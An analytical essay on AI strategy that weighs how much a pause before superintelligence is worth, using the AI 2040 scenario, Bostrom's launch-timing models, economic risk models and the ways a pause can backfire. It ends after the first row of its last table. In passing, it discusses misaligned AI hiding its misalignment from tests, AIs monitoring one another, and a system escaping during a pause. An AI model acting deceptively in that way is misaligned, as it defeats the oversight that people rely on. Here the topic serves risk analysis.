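In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to hold it back until 2040. The agreement starts in 2029 with a pause on all new training runs, and research resumes in 2030 under close inspection. In 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field. Governments then stop increases in capability for about five years so that researchers can work on alignment, with a great deal of help from those AI systems.

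In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo explained why this might take years. A misaligned system that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot rely on tests to reveal every serious error. Developers may also change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, with new training runs each time. If they have to stop and redo some of these runs, the delays add up. Safety measures may also slow training.

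He concluded that a few months would probably be too short and that the work would probably take more than a year. He wasn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thought it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. His hope depended on developing AI researchers that were about as capable as humans and actually aligned. A billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly solve the rest of the problem in a few years.

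Kokotajlo still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent under Plan A. The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, so his estimate reflects that option as well as the benefit of the first ten years.

The team doesn't propose a much longer delay from the start because it doubts that an agreement would last. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the writing, points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, although the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades. He also expects about 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips might escape tracking. The team calculated that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage,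 so the agreement has to achieve its aims before then.

*AI 2040* also considers Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. It is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but expects that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would have had less capable systems to study during the halt than under Plan A, so the next race would begin with less safety progress.

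Others want much more time. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario favours either a halt of more than 25 years or tight limits on compute supply, which he thinks would often provide 15 to 30 years. Another commenter would use a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising intelligence worldwide within 30 years is almost impossible. On the commenter's view, a ten-year delay would end long before people finished the work that was supposed to make it valuable.

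### Doubts about what time can buy

Yudkowsky and Soares place almost no value on one more year. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that three hundred years would be enough for alignment to succeed without retries. If that doubt means a 90 percent chance of failure, three hundred years would raise the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, or one thirtieth of a point a year on average. Lifland's average for Plan A is nearly 300 times as high.

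Despite these different numbers, Kokotajlo shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of failures that nobody notices until it is too late. They disagree about whether people can learn enough before building a superintelligence. Plan A would have independently trained AIs monitor one another and would use the trustworthy ones to work out how to make stronger systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers would need a few chances to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter. If they are right, researchers could not make the most important observations during Plan A's five-year pause at expert level.

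Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less pessimistic but gives no probabilities. In an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026, he said the leading companies' alignment plans could work. These plans combine training a model to have good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and monitoring for bad behaviour. But he knows of no strong argument that they will work for superintelligence, because all the companies' evidence comes from weaker models.

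Irving gave an example from around 2022, when he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot at Google DeepMind. The team trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, then trained it to write poetry. It still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote extremely racist poems. He expects an even larger change when models become more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers could therefore spend a year confirming that current models behave well and learn little about what happens after that change.

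Irving supports slowing down now. One option he described is to pause for at least a few months just before a dangerous training run and move resources from capability work to safety. Developers could then also use safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower. He would prefer that governments negotiate a longer slowdown across several countries, if they can. His new nonprofit, Resolution, will study mathematical models and small experiments that imitate the problems of superhuman systems. This work might show that an approach to alignment has a fundamental flaw, which would be useful even if it offered no replacement.

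Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Hamamoto dates to 12 September 2026. Irving recalls that around 2018, when both men were at OpenAI, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up, while Irving was already more doubtful.

A person can expect alignment to go fairly well and still want an extra year or two. Lifland's figures for Plans D and A imply that the odds of success grow by about half with each added year of takeoff. Starting from a 90 percent chance of success, one added year would raise the chance by about three points and two would raise it by five. Starting from 25 percent, two years would raise it by 18 points. These gains also include the effects of all the other differences between the two plans.

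### How much of the gain comes from time

Lifland estimates that safety research would total 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A. Computing for safety work would rise from the equivalent of 500,000 H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year to the equivalent of 100 billion. Takeoff is only six times as long under Plan A, so the same number of researchers would provide 1,200 researcher-years. Most of the increase to a million comes from having more than 800 times as many researchers.

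Suppose that each doubling of research effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, and that nothing else matters. Plan A involves about 12 more doublings than Plan D, and the longer takeoff accounts for fewer than three of them. Lengthening takeoff from one year to six without adding staff would then raise the chance of success from 25 to 34 percent, compared with 72 percent under Plan A. The first extra year would add about three percentage points.

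The calculation may understate the value of time. A company cannot hire and train thousands of safety researchers in a few weeks, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Part of the gain from a larger staff therefore depends on the delay, but a comparison in which time and staff increase together doesn't show how much.

Greenblatt's Plans D and E come closer to separating the effect of lead time from the effect of safety effort. Neither plan has much lead, yet the risk falls from 75 percent under Plan E to 45 percent under Plan D, using his later estimate for Plan D. A small team with some compute and a few sympathetic managers would apparently reduce the risk more than the nine extra years of lead that Plan A has over Plan C. If so, a company with no lead should first make sure it has such a team.

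Political will can also produce both a longer delay and better decisions. A government that signs a slowdown agreement probably takes the danger seriously, so it might have acted on a warning even without the agreement. A careless government could achieve much less with the same extra year, so a comparison between plans could overstate the effect of the added time. But if governments agree to slow down only after alarming failures, long delays will tend to occur when alignment is unusually hard, and the comparison will understate that effect.

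The estimates also amount to only a few independent observations. All five rows of Lifland's table express one person's view, and a smooth curve through them would describe his beliefs about lead time. Greenblatt co-wrote the scenario, which reuses the letters of his earlier plans. The risk is 75 percent in both the August example and Lifland's Plan D, but both figures come from one small group whose members discuss these questions with each other. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had never worked together.

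Strategists could make their estimates more useful by separating the effect of extra time from the effect of extra staff and compute. Each could estimate the chance of success under Plan D, then estimate it again with an extra year, with more staff and compute but no extra year, and with both, keeping the same leaders throughout. If the gain from both were much larger than the sum of the separate gains, a developer would have good reason to build up its safety team before it starts using its lead.

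## When waiting stops paying

A developer that gains a year of lead does not have to use all of it. As the remaining danger from superintelligence shrinks, each further month of safety work removes less of it. Deaths and background risks continue at much the same rate in the meantime, so at some point launching becomes better than waiting.

### The stopping rule

Suppose that humanity can launch superintelligence whenever it likes, and that its only aim is to reach a good long-term future. Let *h* be the yearly background risk of extinction, and *s* the chance that a launch at time *t* would succeed. Humanity survives until *t* with probability e^(−*ht*), so the overall chance of a good future is

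*W* = e^(−*ht*) · *s*.

If *s* rises at the rate *s*′, *W* changes at the rate e^(−*ht*)(*s*′ − *hs*). Waiting raises *W* as long as *s*′/*s* exceeds *h*. The best time to launch is therefore when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success has fallen to the background risk. This is the rule in a minimalist model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom summarises in his 2026 paper on launch dates.

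The rule uses the proportional gain because background risk only matters in futures where the launch would have succeeded. If the chance of success is 50 percent and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. If safety work during that year raises it by one percentage point, the gain is twenty times the loss.

On the failure curve, the probability of failure *p* falls at the rate *r*, so the chance of success rises at the rate *rp*. Setting *rp*/(1 − *p*) equal to *h* gives the risk at which to launch:

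*p** = *h*/(*r* + *h*).

With *r* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.001, the risk at which to launch is just under 1 percent. The formula does not include the starting risk, so a pessimist and an optimist who agree about *r* and *h* should launch at the same risk, although the pessimist will wait longer to reach it.

The other two curves give nearly the same threshold. On the hazard curve, the proportional gain is *r* times the remaining cumulative hazard, so the developer launches when that hazard equals *h*/*r*. On the odds curve, the developer launches when *p* equals *h*/*r*. Both thresholds are about 1 percent here. From a 50 percent starting risk, the wait is 39 years on the failure curve, 42 on the hazard curve and 46 on the odds curve. From 99 percent, it is 46, 61 and 92 years, so the choice of curve can double a pessimist's wait even though it hardly changes how safe a system should be at launch.

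The rule accounts only for the effects of waiting a moment longer, so it can fail on a threshold curve. If researchers are three years of work short of the threshold, a developer following the rule would launch immediately, even though waiting four years might be much better. In such cases the developer has to compare whole plans.

McAleese proposes a simpler test, under which delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of other existential risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. This test leaves out how fast safety research reduces the risk from AI. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 percent and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a century. The risk from AI is larger, but if research removes only 0.2 percent of it each year, a year of waiting would do harm, because it would add 0.04 percentage points to the chance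 of success and lose 0.08 to background risk.

### Counting only people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, as opposed to an impersonal one that also counts people who might come to exist. About 62 million people die each year, and an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die first.

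He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and the median age, a little over 30. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

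The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − *x*) · 1,400 expected years of life and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if *x* is below about 97 percent. This limit rises to 98.6 percent if life after launch is also twice as good. It falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and makes them no better.

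Launching now and never launching are equally good when the risk is 97 percent. That doesn't mean people should accept a risk that high, because most developers can also launch later. Suppose the risk is 96 percent and falls at the rate *r* = 0.10. Launching now gives 56 expected years, compared with 40 from never launching, but waiting about 16 years before launching gives 770.

Bostrom's *x* is also the chance of human extinction, not of misalignment. He thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable *x*, plausibly as high as 100 percent on his assumptions. But the model gives death a value of zero and includes no worse outcome. If failure could leave people in lasting misery, they should accept less risk.

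### When people now alive should want a launch

Let *m*₀ be yearly mortality before launch (1/40, or 0.025) and *m*₁ yearly mortality after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). The expected number of remaining years for a launch at time *t* is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

The first term is the life people expect to enjoy before launch. The second is the chance of living until launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years that success brings.

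Now consider a slightly longer wait of d*t* years. People gain d*t* years of ordinary life. Safety work lowers the risk by *rp* d*t*, which adds *rp* d*t*/*m*₁ expected years. But people also have a chance *m*₀ d*t* of dying before the launch, and each death forfeits (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ expected years. At the best launch date, the gains and the loss are equal:

1 + *rp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives the launch threshold:

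*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀).

This is almost the same as *h*/(*r* + *h*), with a person's yearly risk of death in place of humanity's yearly risk of extinction. A person's risk is much higher, so people who consider only their own survival should accept a more dangerous launch.

The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent. Launching at once would give 700 expected years.

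| Rate of safety progress *r* | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Expected years with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | none | 700 |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years | 709 |
| 0.08 | 23% | 9.6 years | 854 |
| 0.10 | 19% | 9.5 years | 899 |
| 0.50 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 1,190 |
| 1.00 | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 1,269 |

The wait is longest when the rate of progress is about 0.08. With faster progress, people should wait for a much safer launch, but they reach that level of safety so quickly that the wait is shorter. With slower progress, too many of them would die while waiting for a modest improvement. At a rate of 0.02, the risk is already below the threshold, so they should launch at once.

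If safety progress stopped permanently, *r* would be zero and the threshold would rise to 97 percent. Under the model's assumptions, a developer whose research had stalled at a 30 percent risk would then have a reason to launch immediately. Wrongly concluding that progress has stopped would therefore be dangerous.

These results agree with Bostrom's table of waiting times once his rates are converted to *r*. His "10 percent a year" corresponds to *r* = 0.105 and a wait of 9.4 years, and his "50 percent a year" to *r* = 0.69 and a wait of 3.9 years. The table appears to contain a misprint. For progress of 1 percent a year, it lists a wait of 14.3 years at both 80 and 95 percent initial risk, but the paper's formula gives 31.4 years at 95 percent.

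At *r* = 0.10, the first year of waiting adds about 49 expected years of life, and the ninth adds fewer than three. The gains are small by the best launch date, so missing it by a few years makes little difference. Waiting 15 years gives 867 expected years, only 32 fewer than the best wait, and even a 27-year wait is slightly better than launching immediately. If the starting estimates are right, launching several years too early can be a worse mistake than launching several years too late.

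### What people value about the future

Bostrom tests his results by assuming that people discount the future, giving less weight to a year of life the further away it is. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 present years, while the 40 years without superintelligence are worth 18. People then have much less to gain from a launch, and the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. The launch threshold becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀ + *ρ*), where *ρ* is the discount rate.

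A better life after launch makes people less willing to wait. But this effect is limited, because they benefit only if they live until launch and the launch succeeds. With 3 percent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 34 percent, even if life after launch would be infinitely good. Starting from a 50 percent risk, that takes three and a half years.

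Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Many people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by valuing *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years of life at *x*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), where a higher *γ* means additional years matter less to someone who already has many. He uses *γ* = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. The table gives his waiting times for an initial risk of 50 percent.

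| What people value | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
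| With 3% discounting and life ten times as good after launch | launch at once | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |

These choices change the wait by about a year if safety progress is fast, but if it is slow, they can make the difference between launching immediately and waiting almost three decades. A strategist can therefore leave most of these questions open only if they expect rapid progress.

Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which critics of the paper called arbitrary, would barely change the result. At *r* = 0.10 and a starting risk of 50 percent, even an unlimited lifespan after launch would shorten the wait only from 9.5 to 9.2 years. But if people would live only 60 more years after a successful launch, they should wait 20 years, until the risk is below 7 percent. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would quickly cure ageing, or that the treatments would reach them, should therefore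 want a much longer delay.

### Counting future generations

An impersonal view changes the wait more than any of these adjustments, because it uses humanity's annual risk of extinction as the background risk rather than a person's annual risk of death. With *h* at 0.1 percent a year and *r* = 0.10, the threshold is about 1 percent. The risk takes 39 years to fall from 50 percent to that threshold, four times as long as the wait when only people now alive count. At the mortality rate in Bostrom's model, more than 60 percent of people now alive would die before the launch.

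The length of the wait depends on a background risk that nobody can measure well. At this rate of progress, every tenfold reduction in background risk adds about 23 years. A risk of 1 percent a year gives a wait of 17 years, and a risk of 0.01 percent gives 62 years. The two views would almost agree if the risk of extinction were as high as 2.5 percent a year, which would give humanity a 63 percent chance of dying out within 40 years.

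Many people hold a view somewhere between these two. Suppose people now alive would give up 10 percent of their own expected life for future generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and *r* = 0.10, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would be 7 percent instead of 19. Expected years of life change little around the best date, so a small concern for future people can justify waiting for a much safer launch.

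### How many points a year has to add

We can also write the rule without choosing a curve. For people now alive, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than roughly *m*₀*s* − *m*₁. For future generations, the gain only has to exceed *hs*.

| Chance of success now | Yearly gain needed for people now alive | Yearly gain needed with 0.1% background extinction risk |
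|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.01 points |
| 25% | 0.6 points | 0.03 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.05 points |
| 75% | 1.8 points | 0.08 points |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 0.09 points |

The required gain rises with the chance of success, because people who die during the delay lose more if the launch would have gone well. If a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, as McAleese guesses, another year of delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if the chance of success is below about 43 percent. For future generations, it is worthwhile at every chance of success in the table.

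Lifland's estimates for racing and for a verified slowdown imply an average gain of about five percentage points per year of delay, which is enough to justify waiting whether we count only people now alive or later generations too. Greenblatt's estimates imply that moving from a company's short lead to a ten-year slowdown gains less than 1.5 points a year, starting from an 80 percent chance of success. At that level, the gain would have to be about 1.9 points a year for waiting to benefit people now alive. On his figures, the full ten years would be worth it mainly for later generations, although the first of those years might still help people now alive.

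These comparisons are rough because only part of the estimated gains comes from time and some people might survive an AI takeover. If people now alive survived half of all takeovers and then lived normal lives, preventing a takeover would save fewer of them, so each year of waiting would have to prevent more takeovers to be worthwhile.

### Objections to the narrow moral basis

Commenting on the version Bostrom posted online, one critic objected that ordinary people want more than years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. The critic also thought the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent, since a planner decides for everyone when to operate.

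Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is useful to know what it implies, but he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. Concern for elderly parents favours an earlier launch, even though concern for children favours a later one. People already don't understand most of the technology in their world, and AI might help them understand it. As for consent, a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the options.

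Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This objection is hard to answer within the model, because each generation would count its own possible gain and ignore everyone who came later. A defender of the paper argued that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates. But people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any, and the 20-year example above shows that even a modest concern for them can double the wait.

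Bostrom's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of people killed. By that standard, the 97 percent threshold would permit killing 97 percent of people now so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost everybody would find monstrous. A defender can reply that choosing victims is morally different from accepting a danger that everyone shares. That difference explains why the killing seems worse, but extinction is worse in another way because it leaves nobody to rebuild or have descendants.

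### Who bears the risk

People have 40 years left to live on average, but individuals vary widely. If someone expects to live only ten more years, *m*₀ is 0.1. With *r* = 0.10 and a starting risk of 50 percent, that person should want a launch within about a month. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years, until the risk is below 14 percent. Any launch date therefore exposes some people to more risk than is good for them, while others die before it arrives.

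Bostrom expects people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off (prioritarianism) would therefore shorten the delay. Poor countries have younger populations but shorter lives, and he finds that people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

Bostrom rejects the alternative view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer, which would favour the young and lead to a much later launch. He argues that old age now brings illness and loneliness that superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their wish to keep living suggests that years after 70 are valuable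 to the people who have them, but we can't infer from it how much risk a 20-year-old should bear for their benefit.

Institutions differ in the same way. Suppose humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, while one government sees a 1 percent yearly risk of its own destruction. With *r* = 0.10, humanity should wait until the risk of failure is below 1 percent, but the government would launch at 9 percent. A new safety technique that lowered the risk from 12 to 8 percent could therefore prompt the government to launch, leaving humanity worse off than if the government had kept waiting.

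### Whether the delay would ever end

The average person would still have about 40 years left next year, because births replace deaths. A model in which the best wait is nine years now might therefore seem to give nine years again every time somebody used it.

The formula avoids this problem because it sets a level of risk at which to launch. After one year at *r* = 0.10, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent, and the remaining wait falls from about 9.5 years to 8.5. Repeating the calculation gives the same launch date as long as safety work goes as expected.

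People may still fail to follow the rule. Bostrom compares a developer on launch day to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the cold water. The danger seems much larger up close than it did in advance, so the developer postpones the launch repeatedly. Repeated delays can also happen without any change of mind if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group of leaders would have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually end such delays, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

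### Danger in the years before superintelligence

So far, background risk has been held constant, but AI itself may raise it before anybody launches a superintelligence. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, widespread AI could increase biological risk and spread propaganda. Bostrom adds the risks of autonomous weapon swarms and of a major war caused by rivalry over AI. He doubts that better medicine would arrive quickly enough to offset these dangers, since new treatments need long clinical trials.

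If such dangers raised the yearly mortality of people now alive from 2.5 to 5 percent, the best wait, starting from a 50 percent risk with *r* = 0.10, would fall from 9.5 to about 4 years. If effective treatments for ageing halved mortality instead, the best wait would rise to almost 16 years. Research on ageing, even if unrelated to AI, could therefore make a long delay easier to accept.

Delay can also make civilisation better prepared. Forethought notes that governments and companies would have more time to get used to AI, and that AI tools might improve people's judgment. McAleese says that human cognitive enhancement could lower the risk from AI, while war could raise it. The effects on *h* and *r* can go in opposite directions. A pandemic defence built during the delay lowers background risk, while a war may kill people and stop safety research.

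*h* should include only the dangers that an aligned superintelligence would remove, because only those count in favour of launching. If a nuclear war is as likely after a successful launch as before it, for example, hurrying does nothing to prevent it. If other measures, such as vaccines or arms control, could remove a danger sooner, a developer should also compare launching with waiting and using those measures.

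Aschenbrenner's economic research (2020), as Bostrom summarises it, suggests that the most dangerous period may be a temporary "time of perils" in which a society can build doomsday technologies but is too poor to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can improve the society's long-run chance of survival by shortening this period, even if it raises the near-term danger. For a developer of superintelligence, this argument supports moving faster only if the resulting wealth would pay for safety before the launch.

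### Growth as a reason to accept risk

The economist Jones (2024) compared AI's economic benefits with the risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones's model has a planner decide how long to run an AI that increases growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The result depends heavily on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If people already have most of what they want, becoming far richer does little to justify risking their lives. But the planner accepts much more total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

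Suppose a year at today's living standards is already 80 percent as good as a year could ever be. Unlimited wealth could then make life at most a quarter better. If people live no longer than before, a planner should accept at most a 20 percent chance of extinction to get it. If there is no upper limit on how good a year can be, the acceptable risk has no such cap.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare several futures in which AI takes over the economy. In the best one, a benevolent AI serves human interests, and output may grow 20 to 30 percent a year, about as fast as computing hardware has improved. In the others, misaligned AI drives humans extinct, immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity would tolerate in exchange for this growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk.

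With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay large amounts to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If the risk cannot be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the AI at all. Growiec and Prettner find that they can overturn this result only by letting the value of each moment rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise the total risk.

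This conclusion seems to contradict Bostrom's 97 percent because the models compare different things. The people in Bostrom's model expect to die within decades without superintelligence, and a successful launch multiplies their remaining years by 35. Growiec and Prettner's planner acts for humanity as a whole, and extinction would destroy all the value of humanity's future. Jones's result about mortality points to the same difference, since people accept more danger to avoid death than to become rich. Neither economic result gives a launch date, but both suggest that a developer should not cut a year of safety work merely to gain a year of higher growth.

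### How a pause can backfire

All these calculations assume that a delay only postpones the launch and allows more safety work. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because attempts to pause can have other effects.

If a pause comes too early and nothing visibly goes wrong, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could discredit those who warned of danger if no catastrophe followed. It could also polarise opinion, make some activists violent, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

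Rules may also lead companies to spend their effort on paperwork that does little to reduce the danger, while capability research moves underground or to less careful countries. If a pause exempts national security, more of the work may become military and secret, with less outside oversight and possibly weaker alignment research. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities may jump when it ends, before people have learned to live with weaker systems. McAleese also mentions that this buildup of hardware could raise the risk from AI.

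A pause could also do lasting damage to society. An economic recession might make people see politics as a fight over limited resources. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become totalitarian. A temporary pause could become permanent, and then nobody would ever get the benefits of superintelligence.

Bostrom's steady-progress model can account for this last danger. Starting from a 50 percent risk, with *r* = 0.10, the best wait raises expected life from 700 to 899 years, but a permanent ban would leave people with only 40 years. The wait is better than launching at once only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 23 percent. A one-year pause raises expected life only to 749 years, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is below 7 percent.

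A rebound in capabilities could likewise offset the benefit of a pause. For people now alive, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers a 50 percent risk by at least 1.2 percentage points. If a year of safety work removed 4.8 points of risk but a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards added 4, the net reduction would be 0.8 points. The pause would then do people now alive more harm than good, but it would still help future generations, who need a reduction of only 0.05 points to break even.

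Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to pause, because this needs no enforcement agency and is unlikely to become permanent, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. In early 2026, however, he thought any such lead was only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of the dangers above, especially if it results from a mass movement against AI rather than a technical judgment. If verification works, an international ban could prevent a secret military project, but it would also make a permanent halt more likely because development could not continue elsewhere. He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

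## Whether to spend lead early or late in takeoff

A developer with a year of lead can pause at any point during takeoff. Pausing early produces safety knowledge that may make every later model safer. A late pause lets researchers study something close to the final system, with more capable AI to help them, but a dangerous model exists for longer while they work.

### Waiting for the real system

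Bostrom's revised timing model divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until the developer has a system it could launch. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause before launching it. During the pause, researchers can examine the actual system, run it under restrictions, raise its capabilities gradually and use it for safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

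The windfall fades because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about another year. For several years after that, it returns to roughly the Phase 1 rate, and then it becomes very slow because only fundamental research remains. If researchers spend Δ*t*ₖ years in stage *k*, during which the risk falls at the rate *r*ₖ, the risk at launch is

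*p* = *p*₀e^(−Σ*r*ₖΔ*t*ₖ).

Some invented rates show how much the timing can matter. Suppose *r* is 0.1 a year in Phase 1, 2 a year for the first three months of Phase 2 and 0.7 a year for the following year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, an extra year in Phase 1 lowers it to 45 percent. Spending that year on the finished system instead lowers the risk to 30 percent after three months and to 18 percent by the end of the year.

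The launch threshold for people now alive, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀), still applies if *r* is the rate in the current stage. Suppose *r* falls back to 0.1 after the first 15 months of Phase 2. The best pause is then 13 months if the risk is 10 percent when the system appears, 15 months if it is 50 percent, and about three and a half years if it is 80 percent. Bostrom's calculations, which add discounting and risk aversion, also often favour a pause of months or a few years.

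Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can shorten Phase 1. In some scenarios, the best plan is to hurry through Phase 1 and then pause in Phase 2, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the invented example, moving a year from Phase 1 to Phase 2 leaves the launch date unchanged but lowers the risk from 50 to about 20 percent. He thinks leaders may also have more control over the final pause than over Phase 1, whose length depends on technical difficulty and competition.

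In this model, the danger of AI takeover arises only at launch. Bostrom allows for extra deaths from the misuse of nearly finished AI, but in the model researchers can hold the system for a year with no chance that it escapes. The case for a late pause is weaker if the real chance of escape is large.

### Help from more capable AI

The AI Futures Project also thinks slowing down matters most late in takeoff. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous then, and that smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. It therefore sees a drawback in rules that limit capability research to a constant share of a company's compute. Progress is slow at the start of takeoff, so a proportional cut in research adds many months early on but few near the end.

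One alternative is to bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this rule would allow faster progress than compute limits at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. A cap on monthly risk could also shift the delay towards the end of takeoff, since companies would have to slow down most when the danger was greatest.

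The group also gives a reason to spend more time at low capability levels. Rivals may be able to steal a company's model or train their own models on its outputs. If so, staying at a low level for longer gives them less to copy, while a leader that rushes to a powerful model and then pauses could lose much of its lead to a single theft.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model includes the danger of standing still. Capability rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, which takes 18 months at full speed. The hazard at any moment is

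*λ* = (*h* + *k* × pace)e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause the pace is zero, so the hazard of standing still is *w* = *h*e^(−*S*).

Each month adds *m* to safety knowledge, which removes about a fraction *m* of the hazard still ahead, *A*. As in the earlier formula, the net saving per month of a short pause is

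*v* = *mA* − *w*.

At the start of takeoff, *A* is the full 1.386 that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A month of research at the company's usual effort has *m* = 0.0861, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The first model is weak, so *w* is only 0.00235. The value of a month is therefore

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

This is a saving in cumulative hazard. In terms of probability, the first month raises the chance of survival by about three percentage points.

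Later months of the same pause save less. The developer has already removed part of the hazard ahead, and the knowledge it has gained also makes standing still safer. Both terms shrink by the factor e^(−*mt*) after *t* months, so a 12-month pause counts as

(1 − e^(−12*m*))/*m* = 7.48

effective months. Multiplying by 0.117 gives a saving of 0.875. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent.

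Because the two terms shrink in proportion, *v* keeps the same sign throughout the pause. If the first month is worth taking, every later month is too, and the safest pause uses the whole lead. If the first month does harm, extending the pause at that point can't help.

The table shows the value of a short pause at different points in takeoff, using Gan's formulas and the usual research effort. The last column shows how many times more productive safety research would have to be at each point for a pause then to be worth as much as one at the start, with the hazards unchanged.

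| Month of pause | Hazard still ahead, *A* | Hazard saved by learning, *mA* | Hazard of standing still, *w* | Net value, *v* | Productivity needed to match the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 1 |
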